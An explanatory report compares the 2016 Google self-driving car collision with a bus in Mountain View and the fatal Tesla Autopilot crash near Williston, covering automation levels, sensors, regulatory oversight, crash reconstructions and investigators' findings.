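# What the 2016 Google and Tesla crashes showed about the oversight of automated driving

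## The technology and the agencies in 2016

On 14 February 2016, a Lexus SUV that Google was testing in Mountain View, California, struck the side of a city bus while driving itself. No one was injured. On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S hit a semitrailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver, who had switched on Autopilot, Tesla's package for automatic steering and speed control. Both crashes happened under the same federal vehicle law, and comparing them is useful mainly because the cars were so different. Google's car was a prototype with a trained test driver in the front seat, while the Tesla was a commercial product with its owner in the driver's seat.

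### Who watches the road

Engineers classify automated cars by how they divide driving between the person and the machine. The usual scale has six levels and comes from SAE International, an engineers' association that writes technical standards for the vehicle industry. The table below follows SAE's *Automated Driving*, a summary of the scale's January 2014 first edition. "Fallback" means whoever has to take over when the automation reaches its limits.

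| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system share them | Driver | Driver | Some kinds of driving |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Some kinds of driving |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | Driver, when the system asks | Some kinds of driving |
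| 4, high automation | System | System | System | Some kinds of driving |
| 5, full automation | System | System | System | Wherever a human could drive |

The main difference between Level 2 and Level 3 is whether the human or the system monitors the road. A Level 2 car steers and controls its speed at the same time, which can feel like being driven, but the human must monitor the road throughout. At Level 3 the system monitors the road, and the human has to respond only when the system signals that it needs help. A Level 4 car needs no human help, but only within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions that its makers designed it for. Levels 3 to 5 are collectively called "automated driving systems".

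An automation level describes the features the driver has switched on, not the car as a whole. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, closed a federal investigation of the Tesla with its *ODI Resume* (2017). That report classified Autopilot as Level 1 with only the cruise control engaged and Level 2 with the automatic steering also engaged. The Williston driver had both on.

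A system's level describes the role that the design gives to each party, regardless of how people behave. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), the revised edition of the standard, gives the example of a driver who stops monitoring the road while adaptive cruise control is on. That person still has the role of driver and is neglecting it. By the same reasoning, a Tesla whose owner looks away for several minutes is still a Level 2 car, not a Level 3 car, and nobody is watching the road.

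The revised edition of the industry's standard appeared nearly five months after the Williston crash. The 2014 edition had defined only the three highest levels in detail, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). At the time of the crash, the standard therefore gave the least detail about the kind of system that customers were buying.

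Google's car is harder to classify. In November 2015 Google wrote to NHTSA about a "Level 4" design whose occupants would not need to be available to take control at any time during a trip. Google was using NHTSA's scale, not SAE's. NHTSA introduced that scale in May 2013, with five levels from 0 to 4, as the Center for Automotive Research's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy Overview and Comments* explains. Its Level 4 was the highest level and roughly covered SAE's Levels 4 and 5. The Lexus that hit the bus did not yet match the design Google described. State law required its test driver to sit in the front seat, ready to grab the wheel, as The Washington Times (2016) reported. The Lexus is probably best described as a Level 4 system under development, with a human as backup.

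CBS News' *DMV*, an Associated Press story, called the Lexus a self-driving car, which is fair if readers are also told about the test driver. Press reports that gave the Tesla the same label misled readers by implying that the car was responsible for watching for trucks, a job that Autopilot's design left to the driver. Google's software failed at its own task when it misjudged a bus, but in the Tesla crash the driver was supposed to notice the trailer and did not react. Readers who think both cars were self-driving will look for better software and may never consider the driver's inattention.

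Tesla's name for its system, Autopilot, could mislead drivers. In a statement attached to the NTSB report, board member Christopher Hart wrote that airline pilots know they still have a crucial role when the autopilot is controlling the plane, while ordinary drivers may conclude from the word that they need not pay any attention.

### What the sensors measure

Automated cars at any level work in the same basic way. Sensors collect data about the surroundings, computers turn the data into instructions, and motors carry out the instructions through the steering, brakes and throttle. A car can therefore miss an obstacle because a sensor fails to detect it or because the software discards the sensor's signal.

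A camera records light, so it is the sensor used for anything marked with paint or colour, such as lane lines, signs and brake lights. Software identifies the shapes in the image, usually by comparing them with many examples. It can make mistakes when an object looks unlike the examples or when glare or darkness makes the image unclear. NHTSA found that the chip for the Tesla's camera came from the supplier Mobileye and relied on a large set of images of the backs of vehicles.

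Radar sends out radio waves and times the echo. The echo from a car 150 metres ahead returns in about a millionth of a second, and a shift in its frequency shows how fast the gap is closing. Radar works in the dark and in fog, but it gives only a coarse outline of an object. Road signs and bridges return echoes too, so designers have to filter out much of what it picks up.

Lidar does the same timing with pulses of laser light. Its many narrow beams produce a three-dimensional map of points, with accurate distances and recognisable shapes, by day or night. Heavy rain and fog degrade it, and in 2016 the units were bulky and expensive. *Google self-driving car collides with bus in minor accident* (2016), an article in the trade magazine Vision Systems Design, describes a lidar on the roof of Google's car and cameras on its exterior. The Tesla had no lidar. It had a forward camera, a forward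 radar and ultrasonic sensors, which time the echoes of high-pitched sound. This sound fades quickly in air, so the sensors reach only a few metres. They are suited to parking and detecting a car in the next lane, but they cannot detect a truck far down the road.

### Braking, cruise control and steering

Emergency braking, cruise control and lane keeping can all draw on the same camera and radar, which makes them easy to confuse.

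Automatic emergency braking activates only when it predicts an imminent collision. On the Tesla, it worked whether or not Autopilot was engaged, and it was on by default each time the driver started the car. The camera and the radar had to detect the same threat before the system braked, which reduced unnecessary hard braking. Its main purpose was to make crashes less severe, though it could sometimes prevent them.

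Traffic-Aware Cruise Control works continuously once the driver sets it. It holds the chosen speed on a clear road and slows behind a slower vehicle to keep a set gap, braking at up to half the acceleration of gravity, or about 11 mph per second. Autosteer keeps the car in its lane by following the lane markings and any vehicle directly ahead, and the driver can engage it only after engaging the cruise control. "Autopilot" usually refers to these two functions together. "Lane keeping" can also refer to a separate, much weaker function in the same Tesla, which steered the car back if it drifted toward an occupied lane. Autosteer disabled that function while it was running.

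The SAE scheme does not class emergency braking as driving automation, because it intervenes only for a moment and leaves the driver's role unchanged. Even a Level 0 car can have it. At Levels 3 to 5, avoiding crashes is one of the system's functions, a rule that SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) preserves. Google's software had to avoid the bus as part of driving, whereas the Tesla's emergency brake was an extra safeguard behind a human driver. Tesla had also designed that safeguard for vehicles ahead in the same lane, not for vehicles crossing the car's path.

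### Who had power over what

Under American law, the states broadly oversee drivers and the federal government oversees vehicles. NHTSA's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016) sets out the division. States license drivers, register vehicles, write and enforce traffic laws, and make the rules on insurance and liability. NHTSA sets safety standards for new vehicles, checks compliance and manages recalls. This division becomes awkward once the car does some of the driving. NHTSA acknowledged this, writing that its regulation of such equipment would increasingly resemble licensing a non-human driver.

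US vehicle makers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet every federal standard in force. Unlike a new medicine, a new vehicle system does not need government approval before it goes on sale. In a letter to Google dated 4 February 2016, ten days before the collision with the bus, NHTSA (2016) explained that it does not approve vehicles and judges whether a product conforms only through its own compliance tests.

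No federal standard covered a system like Autopilot, so self-certification meant little for it, and Tesla needed no federal approval when it released the system in October 2015. Some customers received it as a software update to a car they already owned. About a third of the vehicles that NHTSA later examined had been driven before Autopilot was installed. Federal standards tend to arrive late. Electronic stability control, which reduces skidding, began to appear on new cars in the 1990s, and the federal rule that required it on all new light vehicles took effect in September 2011.

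The federal standards were a bigger obstacle for Google. The company wanted to build a car with no steering wheel or pedals, but the brake standard requires a foot control. NHTSA was willing to treat the self-driving system as the "driver" but said it could not override the plain words of a rule through interpretation, so Google would need an exemption or a new regulation. A car with ordinary controls and new steering software did not have this problem.

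NHTSA's main power over Autopilot applied after the cars were sold. A manufacturer must recall vehicles that have a safety-related defect, which is a flaw that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, even where no standard applies. The agency starts defect investigations with a preliminary evaluation, which it may close or upgrade to an engineering analysis. Its inquiry into Tesla was a preliminary evaluation covering 43,781 cars.

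California had more authority over Google. Its testing rules took effect on 16 September 2014, and Government Technology reported that they required test drivers to complete a training program and sit in the driver's seat. The rules did not cover Autopilot. Under the state's Vehicle Code, as published by LegiScan, having adaptive cruise control, lane keep assist or emergency braking does not make a car an "autonomous vehicle" if those systems cannot drive it without a human's control or monitoring.

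As a result, Google's test cars, which had professional drivers, were regulated more tightly than Teslas with Autopilot, which needed no permit even though customers drove them. The reasoning was that a state-licensed driver remained in charge of the Tesla, but this holds only if the driver supervises the system.

The state was then planning another permit, for putting autonomous vehicles into public use. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2015), a draft of the rules for that permit, would have required manufacturers to submit results from a third-party demonstration test and certify that their cars could not run in autonomous mode outside the areas they had declared. The draft, too, exempted driver assistance. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a newer version of the testing rules, uses the SAE scale to limit its coverage to Levels 3 to 5, so it still excludes Level 2.

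The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, determines their probable causes and recommends changes, but it cannot compel anyone to adopt them. It does not assign fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. Its mandate includes evaluating other transport agencies, so it can criticise NHTSA in public. NHTSA investigates whether a crashed vehicle has a defect that the law obliges the maker to fix, whereas the NTSB examines why the crash happened and what might prevent another. The NTSB can therefore find that a car's design contributed to a death even if the car has no legal defect.

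### From February 2016 to September 2017

- **14 February 2016:** Google's Lexus strikes the bus in Mountain View.
- **23 February 2016:** Google reports the crash to California regulators, according to The Quint's *Google’s Self-Driving Car Strikes Public Bus in California*. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles posts the report on 29 February.
- **7 May 2016:** The Tesla driver dies near Williston.
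- **28 June 2016:** NHTSA opens its preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Autopilot and emergency braking. The NTSB learns of the crash through this step and sends its own team on 13 July.
- **20 September 2016:** NHTSA releases its federal policy on automated vehicles, which NHTSA (2017) described in written testimony as a first step in supporting the technology.
- **23 September 2016:** Tesla sends its cars version 8 of the Autopilot software, with changes to the warnings for drivers who take their hands off the wheel.
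- **30 September 2016:** SAE International publishes the revised edition of its levels.
- **19 January 2017:** NHTSA closes the Tesla evaluation without identifying a defect.
- **12 September 2017:** The NTSB adopts its Williston report, which lists Autopilot's design among the contributing causes.

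## The Google car and the bus

El Camino Real runs through Mountain View with three lanes in each direction, and in places the right-hand lane is wide enough for two lines of cars. A driver who waits in the middle of that lane to turn right holds up everyone behind who wants to go straight on. Google's cars originally did this. A few weeks before the crash, according to Waymo's *Scenes from the streets* (2016), the team taught them to hug the curb before a right turn, as human drivers do, so that other traffic could pass on the left. (Google's car project took the name Waymo when it became a separate company in December 2016. The text comes from its monthly report for February.)

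*Google Self-Driving Car Caused its First Accident* (Crowe, 2016) quotes at length the accident report that Google filed with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). On the afternoon of 14 February, the Lexus was driving itself east in the far right lane toward Castro Street.

1. The Lexus signalled a right turn on red and moved to the right side of the lane, passing cars that were waiting to go straight.
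2. Sandbags around a storm drain blocked its path, and it stopped.
3. The light turned green, and the cars on its left began to move past.
4. After a few of them had gone by, the Lexus started back toward the centre of the lane to get around the sandbags. A bus was coming up from behind. The test driver saw it in the left mirror and expected it to slow or stop.
5. About three seconds later the left front of the Lexus hit the right side of the bus. The Lexus was moving at less than 2 mph and the bus at about 15 mph.

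Both vehicles were in the same lane throughout, so no painted line separated them.

Google's report mentions damage to the Lexus's left front fender, left front wheel and one sensor. Photographs and video from the public transit agency that owned the bus show a harder impact than the report suggests. Pritchard (2016), in *Video shows Google self-driving car hit bus*, describes a flattened tyre and a radar unit that tore off the Lexus and lodged between two doors of the bus, cracking a glass panel. The Lexus had to be towed. The agency estimated the damage to the bus at $2,000 to $3,000. None of the 15 passengers, the bus driver or Google's test driver was injured.

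### A wrong prediction

Self-driving software detects and tracks the objects around the car, predicts what each will do next, and then chooses a path that keeps clear of them. Google's software detected and tracked the bus. "We saw the bus, we tracked the bus," Chris Urmson, the head of Google's project, said in an interview for *Google self-driving car strikes bus on California street* (Pritchard, 2016) when the accident report came out. But the software wrongly predicted that the bus would yield.

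Google gave two reasons for that prediction. According to its monthly report, the software predicted that the bus would give way because the Lexus was ahead of it. In March, Urmson told a conference audience that the software had also estimated that the bus lacked the space to get through, as CIO's *Google explains why its self-driving car crashed into that bus* reports. The bus driver saw plenty of room, according to Urmson's account in Business Insider's *Google's self-driving car hit a bus*. The two reasons are compatible, and both depend on the assumption that the bus driver would judge the situation as the software did.

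The car had already detected the bus, so a better sensor would not have prevented this crash. The car needed to predict more accurately how a bus driver would respond to a nearly stationary car at the curb.

The software also took too long to drop its prediction that the bus would yield. A bus at 15 mph covers 66 feet in three seconds, and a driver who meant to yield would have been slowing for much of that distance. This bus was still doing about 15 mph when the Lexus hit it. Urmson said there was "some momentum involved" once the Lexus had started to pull out, but that explains little, since a car moving more slowly than a pedestrian can stop within inches. Google's account explains why the software first predicted that the bus would yield, but not why the car kept moving as the bus kept coming.

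Google had a procedure that might have caught the error. Google (2016) wrote in its monthly report for January 2016 that it tested every software change in a simulator before putting it on the road, in one case by re-driving its whole history of more than two million miles. The curb-hugging feature presumably went through similar tests. But the older recordings came from cars that waited in the middle of the lane. They could not show how a bus driver responds to a car that pulls out from the curb, so the simulation had to rely on an assumption about the driver's response. If that assumption matched the one in the prediction software, the test would not have revealed the error.

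### A backup with the same assumption

The test driver was there to catch such mistakes and had time to catch this one. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, calculated from company reports that Google's test drivers took control an average of 0.83 seconds after a car alerted them to a failure. In this case the software detected no failure, so it gave no alert. The driver was watching the bus and had about three seconds to react, but did nothing because the driver also expected it to yield.

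A human backup adds the most safety when the human and the machine make different mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software wrongly expects another vehicle to yield once in 1,000 merges, and that a test driver misses one in 100 of those errors. If the two failures are unrelated, they happen together once in 100,000 merges. But if the same cue misleads both, such as the car being ahead of the bus, the driver will miss most of the software's errors, and the combined rate will approach one in 1,000.

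Google is teaching its cars to drive more like people, which can make their mistakes harder for a test driver to catch. A test driver will quickly notice a car that brakes for a shadow, but is much less likely to object to a merge that he or she would have tried too. The crash is only one case, though, and Google is the only source for what the driver was thinking. A driver who had come to trust the car would have behaved the same way.

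### Responsibility and the repair

Google wrote that "we clearly bear some responsibility" because there would have been no collision if its car had not moved. It also called the crash the kind of misunderstanding that human drivers have every day. Urmson told Pritchard that the question was "not black and white" and that he believed the Lexus was moving before the bus began to pass.

The transit agency reviewed its footage and concluded that its driver was not responsible. The video supports that conclusion, because it shows little more than a car's length between the bus and the vehicle in front of it, which was a poor gap to pull into from near standstill.

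No public authority determined who was at fault at the time. The DMV said determining fault was not its job, and the local police had no report of the crash, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Takes Partial Blame After Self-Driving Car Hit Bus* (2016). Consumer Watchdog noted that NHTSA's head, Mark Rosekind, said the agency was seeking more information. An independent claims adjuster had still not determined liability in March. The usual description of this crash as the first that a Google car caused therefore rests on Google's partial admission and the transit agency's interpretation of its own video.

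Google's engineers replayed the crash in the simulator with thousands of variations. They then changed the software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield than other vehicles. Korosec (2016), in *Google at SXSW*, reports roughly 3,500 hours of new tests to prevent a repeat. As Google described it, the repair was narrow because it corrected the software's expectations about only one class of vehicle, and the next driver who declined to yield might be in a small car. Urmson told the conference he was confident there would be another day like that of the crash, and that worse days would come.

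Consumer Watchdog, a California advocacy group that had long criticised the project, drew a harsher lesson. In *Google Robot Car Sideswipes Bus On Valentines Day*, its privacy director, John Simpson, said the cars could not cope with everyday driving. He wanted the police to attend every crash of a self-driving car and the companies to publish all video and technical data. He also wanted regulators to keep requiring a human driver who could take over, a rule Google opposed.

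The crash supports the demand for data better than the demand for a driver. The public saw video of the collision only because the other vehicle was a bus with eight cameras and an owner subject to public records law. Google had no duty to release its own footage, as Consumer Watchdog complained in *Bus Video & Photos Show Google Self-Driving Car At Fault*. But the Lexus already had a licensed driver in it, and Simpson conceded that this driver had failed to step in.

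Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, said that the crash left him no more and no less optimistic, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Google Self-Driving Car Hits Public Bus Near Mountain View Headquarters*, a newspaper story that the group reposted. He thought that a crash was going to happen eventually and that nobody had yet shown that the technology was ready for a wide range of conditions. A single collision at 2 mph seems to prove little either way, and judging the cars requires looking at their longer record.

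### Seventeen accidents

In November 2015 Google said that its project had been involved in 17 minor accidents in six years and more than two million miles, and that "not once was the self-driving car the cause of the accident." The Los Angeles Times article *Google acknowledges 11 accidents with its self-driving cars* (2015) pointed out that when the company acknowledged its first 11 accidents in May of that year, it had published no records of them, so enthusiasts and critics had only its word to go on.

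Documents published since then confirm the total. Google (2015) described the first 12 accidents one by one in its monthly report for May 2015. Favarò, Nader and colleagues (2017), in *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*, list another five Google crashes between June and November 2015 in their table of reports to the state, and the bus crash brought the total to 18.

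In eight of the first 12 accidents, another vehicle ran into the back of Google's car. In August 2011, however, a Google employee driving one of the cars on an errand hit a vehicle that had stopped in traffic. Google's "never the cause" statement was still accurate because a person was driving, but it applied only to the software, not to the whole fleet. Based on the two lists, the software was driving at the moment of impact in ten of the 17 cases and a person was driving in five. In the other two, the test driver had taken over moments earlier.

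Google did not always keep these categories apart. Urmson (2016), in *Testimony of Dr. Chris Urmson, Director, Self-Driving Cars, Google*, told a Senate committee a month after the bus crash that all 17 had happened "while driving autonomously". Google's list contradicts this, and the mistake made the software's record look worse than it was.

By the end of January 2016, Google's cars had covered 1,419,672 miles in autonomous mode and 988,925 miles with a person driving, so people had driven about two-fifths of the total.

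Even the autonomous miles are far too few to judge the risk of death. California had about one road death for every 108 million miles, according to Dixit and colleagues. At that rate, ordinary drivers would average roughly 0.013 deaths over 1.4 million miles, so zero deaths was likely even if the software was a good deal worse than a human driver.

### The first disengagement report

California also required companies to report disengagements, when a test car leaves autonomous mode because the system hands over control or the test driver takes it. Google's first report covered September 2014 to November 2015 and contained 341 disengagements. In 272 cases the system detected a failure and handed over, and in 69 the test driver stepped in for safety. For that period, Waymo's *Disengagement Report* (2016), the following year's filing, gives a distance of 424,331 miles and rates of 0.64 handovers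 and 0.16 driver interventions per thousand miles.

Consumer Watchdog described the 341 events as failures of the technology. That description fits the handovers, although Google set its thresholds low on purpose and many of the faults may have been harmless. The 69 interventions are more informative. Dixit and colleagues report that Google replayed them in its simulator and concluded that 13 would have ended in a collision if the driver had not intervened. The test drivers therefore deserve part of the credit for the software's clean record, and the 13 cases show that human backup worked against some errors, even though it did not prevent the bus crash.

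The number of reported disengagements is a poor measure of safety. State rules exempted routine disengagements, so each company had to judge which ones were necessary for safety. Waymo said it had many thousands of routine disengagements a year. Mercedes-Benz reported about 980 disengagements per thousand miles, while Tesla reported none and supplied no other data. The gap probably reflects how and where the companies tested, and what they chose to count, as much as how well their cars drove.

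A disengagement count also leaves out any mistake that nobody notices in time. Waymo's filing lists seven disengagements for February 2016, the month of the bus crash, and attributes none of them to a wrong prediction about another road user. Waymo's disengagement rate fell that year from 0.80 to 0.20 per thousand miles. A reader with only that figure would think the car was improving fast and would not know about the crash.

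### Studies of the early crash reports

Dixit and colleagues examined the 12 crashes that companies had reported to California by February 2016. All of them happened at low speed near intersections, and the bus crash was the only one in which they found the automated car at fault. Favarò and colleagues extended the count to 26 crashes by March 2017 and found the automated car not at fault in 22. Rear-end collisions, usually with a conventional car running into the back of the automated one, made up 62% of the crashes, compared with about 30% for conventional vehicles.

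These studies relied on reports written by the companies, so they share the weaknesses of those reports. Google's report described only the damage to its own car, and both teams recorded no damage to the bus. The transit agency put the damage to the bus at $2,000 or more.

Comparisons with human drivers are even less reliable. Dixit and colleagues calculated one crash per 47,148 miles for Google's cars and one per 2.07 million miles for ordinary vehicles in California. Favarò and colleagues put the rate for ordinary vehicles nationwide at one per 500,000 miles. The human baseline therefore varies about fourfold depending on the database used. Companies also had to report every crash involving their test cars, however minor, while many minor crashes between ordinary drivers never reach an official record.

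The two teams explained the rear-end crashes differently. Favarò and colleagues suggested that the technology was effectively preventing other kinds of collision, so rear-end crashes dominated. Dixit and colleagues thought that the drivers behind had expected the automated cars to behave differently. If so, most of the early crashes, like the bus crash, happened because someone wrongly guessed what the other vehicle would do, but in these it was usually the human driver. Twenty-six reports are too few to decide between the two explanations, and both could be partly true.

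## The fatal Tesla crash near Williston

Joshua Brown was alone in his Tesla when he died in the crash near Williston. He had a truck in plain view for at least seven seconds, but the car's log recorded no reaction from him. Google's test driver had about three seconds to react to the bus, and misjudged what it would do.

### The road and the collision

About five miles west of Williston, US Highway 27A has two lanes in each direction with a wide median between them. Driveways and side roads join it directly, without the ramps of a freeway, and gaps in the median let vehicles turn left across the oncoming lanes. NE 140th Court, a small paved road, leads south from one of these gaps. The highway is straight for several miles, but eastbound drivers come over a slight crest and descend a gentle grade before they reach the junction.

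Brown was driving east on the afternoon of Saturday, 7 May 2016. The NTSB reconstructed his last minutes mainly from the car's log, which Tesla decoded. He engaged Autosteer for the last time 6.2 minutes and about 6.7 miles before the crash. NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* (2018), the report of a team the regulator sent to the site, adds that he set the cruise control to 65 mph, the speed limit, about five minutes before the crash and then raised it three times. The last increase, to 74 mph, came 1 minute 51 seconds before impact. The car travelled more than two miles after that and recorded no steering, braking or other input from him.

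The driver of an oncoming tractor-trailer moved into the left-turn lane, entered the gap in the median and turned across the eastbound lanes toward NE 140th Court. Autopilot did not slow the car, the collision warning did not sound and the emergency brake did not engage, because Tesla had not designed any of them to recognise a vehicle crossing the car's path. At 4:36 p.m. the Tesla, in the right-hand lane, hit the side of the trailer at 74 mph.

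The lower edge of the trailer was a little over three feet above the ground, so the front of the car passed underneath and the trailer tore off the roof. Brown was wearing his seat belt, but it could not protect him. The car lost only about 10 mph under the trailer, which was probably too little to trigger the airbags. It came out on the far side, drifted off the right side of the road, went through two wire fences and broke a utility pole 8.4 seconds after the first impact. The airbags inflated only then. The car travelled about 910 feet from the trailer before stopping in a front yard. The truck driver was unhurt.

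A motorist told police that the Tesla had overtaken her about a mile before the junction while she was doing 85 mph. This cannot be right, because the car's log shows that it had held a steady 74 mph for nearly two minutes and had been slower before that. In a later speed survey near the junction, 85% of vehicles were doing 69 mph or less, so Brown was driving a little faster than most people on that road.

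### How much time there was

The NTSB calculated from the highway's profile that the two drivers could have seen each other from 1,132 feet away. A car at 74 mph covers about 108.5 feet per second, so each driver had up to 10.4 seconds to respond.

To see whether Brown could have stopped in that time, add the distance the car covers while the driver reacts to the distance it covers while braking. For a speed *v*, a reaction time *t* and a deceleration *a*:

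stopping distance = *v* × *t* + *v*² ÷ (2 × *a*)

If Brown had reacted in 1.5 seconds and braked firmly on a dry road at 0.7 g, or about 22.5 feet per second per second, the car would have travelled 163 feet before the brakes came on and 261 feet afterwards, a total of 424 feet. He could have ignored the road for the first six and a half seconds and still have stopped short of the truck. Under the same assumptions, stopping from 65 mph would have taken about 345 feet, so the extra speed added about 80 feet, which would not have decided the outcome for a driver who was watching.

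When NHTSA closed its defect investigation, it estimated a shorter time, saying the trailer should have been visible for at least seven seconds. Its crash team tested the view in December 2016 by placing a rented truck in the gap in the median and driving a sedan toward it. Herrera, a NHTSA investigator, notes in the slide presentation *Special Crash Investigations Program* (2018) that the sedan's driver could at first see only the top of the truck. The rest came into view as the sedan got closer.

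The table compares the two agencies' distances. The last column shows how long a driver at 74 mph could have waited before reacting and still have stopped within 424 feet.

| What the eastbound driver could see | Distance to impact | Time to impact | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sight of the truck, in NHTSA's test | 1,447 feet | 13.3 seconds | 9.4 seconds |
| The truck, by the NTSB's calculation | 1,132 feet | 10.4 seconds | 6.5 seconds |
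| The whole truck, in NHTSA's test | 958 feet | 8.8 seconds | 4.9 seconds |
| The whole truck and the junction, the basis of NHTSA's estimate | 787 feet | 7.25 seconds | 3.3 seconds |

The agencies' estimates differ mostly because they define "visible" differently. NHTSA's seven seconds is a cautious minimum that counts only the time when the driver could take in the entire scene, and it still leaves more than three seconds to spare.

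All these figures overstate Brown's opportunity in one respect, because a truck waiting in a median is not yet a hazard. Brown had the right of way and could reasonably expect the truck to stay where it was. The truck became a hazard when it started to move, but there is little evidence of when that was. Someone moved the truck the day after the crash, which made some of the data in its engine computer unavailable. NHTSA's team had to assume that the truck started from a standstill in the median and accelerated like an average loaded truck, at 0.11 g. On those assumptions, it would have taken between 6.3 and 7.3 seconds to reach the point of impact.

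Brown needed to start reacting 3.9 seconds before impact to stop in time. If we take the middle of NHTSA's range, the truck had by then been moving for almost three seconds and had reached about 7 mph. He therefore had about three seconds to notice that the truck was pulling out. That is enough for a driver who is watching the road, but it is much less than 10.4 seconds.

The Tesla's driver might have avoided the crash by slowing down early, without stopping completely. The car struck the trailer about 45 feet behind the front of a truck that was nearly 72 feet long. At the truck speed NHTSA estimated, the remaining 26 feet would have cleared his path in little more than a second.

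### The truck driver's part

Florida law required the truck driver to yield. In December 2016 the Florida Highway Patrol cited him for failing to do so, a noncriminal traffic violation.

The truck driver declined to give the police a formal statement and refused the NTSB's requests for an interview. He first told NHTSA's team that he had not seen the Tesla before the crash, but in a second interview he said that he had stopped in the median, let an eastbound vehicle pass, seen nothing else coming and pulled out. He said that the Tesla came over the crest only after that, and that he thought he had time to finish the turn.

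The second account is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. A motorist following the truck told the NTSB that he saw the Tesla come over the crest before the truck began to turn, and that he thought the car would have to slow down. In NHTSA's visibility test, a driver sitting in the truck in the median could see the whole approaching sedan when it was 1,184 feet from the point of impact. The Tesla would have needed 10.9 seconds to cover that distance. If the truck took at most 7.3 seconds to reach the same point, the Tesla was in full view for at least three and a half seconds before the truck moved.

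The gap in traffic was also too short. Highway design guidelines allow 8.2 seconds for a truck of this kind to turn left across two lanes, and the Tesla was about seven seconds away. The truck driver had room to wait, because the opening in the median was big enough to hold the entire truck.

The NTSB could not determine how much, if at all, marijuana had impaired him. Paramedics drew his blood about an hour and a half after the crash, and it contained 3.1 nanograms per millilitre of THC, the drug's main psychoactive compound. In one study that the NTSB cites, volunteers who smoked a marijuana cigarette averaged 84 nanograms within minutes and 1.2 three hours after they started. In another, regular users still had as much as 2 nanograms after a week without the drug. His result could therefore reflect use that afternoon or frequent use that had stopped a day or more earlier. He stayed at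 the scene for more than 90 minutes, and the police recorded no signs of impairment.

Federal rules also required the trucking company to have the truck driver tested for drugs and alcohol after a fatal crash. He owned the company and was its only driver, and the test never took place.

The truck driver had 15 phone conversations while driving that day, but the last one ended 25 minutes before the crash. The NTSB found no evidence that his phone was distracting him when he turned.

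### Causes the investigators excluded

The weather was clear and the road was dry. Inspectors found no fault in either vehicle that would have affected its steering or stopping. The view along the highway was longer than the design guidelines recommend, and there was too little traffic to justify a signal at the junction. Toxicology tests on Brown found no alcohol or other drugs.

The NTSB also found no evidence that either driver was tired. Brown's family said he had slept well all week. The finding is less certain for the truck driver, because investigators reconstructed his rest from his phone records and his own logbook, and his company had repeatedly broken the rules on drivers' working hours.

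The trailer had no side guards, barriers that can stop a car from sliding underneath, and US rules did not require them. European rules cover only side guards meant to keep pedestrians and cyclists from falling under the wheels. Stronger guards designed to stop cars exist, and researchers typically test them at 35 mph. The Tesla was going more than twice as fast and, because energy rises with the square of speed, carried about four and a half times as much energy as it would have at 35 mph. The NTSB therefore thought it unlikely that guards would have made much difference to Brown's injuries. They might have helped if he or the car had first braked to about 35 mph, which takes roughly two and a half seconds of hard braking.

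### The bright sky

When the crash became public, Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed "the white side of the tractor trailer against a brightly lit sky". The Senate Commerce Committee's *Thune Seeks Answers from Elon Musk on Autopilot Technology* quotes the phrase, and Electrek reprinted the whole statement. An early story in the Las Vegas Review-Journal blamed the car's cameras for failing to tell the trailer from the sky.

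The sun was high and behind Brown, not in his eyes, and NHTSA's team found that it lit the objects ahead of the car. The motorist behind the truck, who was facing the other way, said glare was not a problem for him either.

According to NHTSA, the camera's software would not have treated the side of a trailer as a genuine target, so the failure can be explained without the lighting. Tesla's explanation presented this design limit as bad luck with the light. Nobody can check how the trailer looked to the camera, because the images that investigators recovered from the car came from an earlier, unrelated event.

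### The film, and why Brown did not react

The truck driver gave reporters a second-hand account that Brown had been playing a Harry Potter film. The truck driver's lawyer told Fortune (2016) that a witness who reached the wreck had seen the film still playing, but that he could not verify this. In the same article, a Highway Patrol sergeant said that there was a portable DVD player in the car. Dooley (2016) reported in *After Fatal Autopilot Crash, Laptop, DVD Player Found in Tesla* that the patrol had also found a laptop and a laptop mount. The patrol then contradicted the witness's account by saying that neither device was running after the crash, according to a Reuters report quoted in an article on the AI Incident Database.

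The NTSB released its files in June 2017. It had reviewed the phone and other devices and found no evidence that any was in use, according to Insurance Journal's *Report Offers Details But No Finding of Cause of Tesla Crash* (2017). A lawyer for Brown's family told Fortune (2017) that reports that he had been watching a film were "unequivocally false", and Electrek wrote that the files appeared to confirm he had not.

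Investigators were more cautious in their official findings. The NTSB examined the phone and one laptop, but the results were inconclusive because both were badly damaged. Brown's phone records show no calls or texts near the time of the crash, but they may be incomplete. His sister said she received a text from him at 4:03 p.m., during the drive, and investigators could not trace the device that sent it.

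NHTSA's team contradicted the Highway Patrol, writing that neither the police inspection nor its own had found a portable DVD player. The team also found no discs. It thought the laptop had probably been in its mount on the passenger side, and it inferred from Brown's injuries that he was facing right at impact. He could have been looking at the laptop or the car's central touchscreen, or turning away at the last instant. The team listed distraction by a film as "unknown". No reliable evidence supports the film story, and news reports should not have presented it as fact, but the investigators did not disprove it.

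The NTSB concluded that Brown was not paying attention to the driving but could not determine why. Its evidence included long stretches of the trip when the car did not detect his hands on the wheel. The 1 minute 51 seconds without input does not by itself show inattention, because even an attentive driver might have had nothing to do. The road was straight, Autopilot was steering, and the car detected no vehicle ahead in its lane for the last 95 seconds.

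The final seconds are much stronger evidence, because a two-second glance away from the road cannot explain them. Brown would have seen the truck before or after the glance. Either he looked away for considerably longer, or he saw the truck and expected the car to brake. The log cannot show which happened, because both would leave the same record.

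## Four views of what the crashes showed

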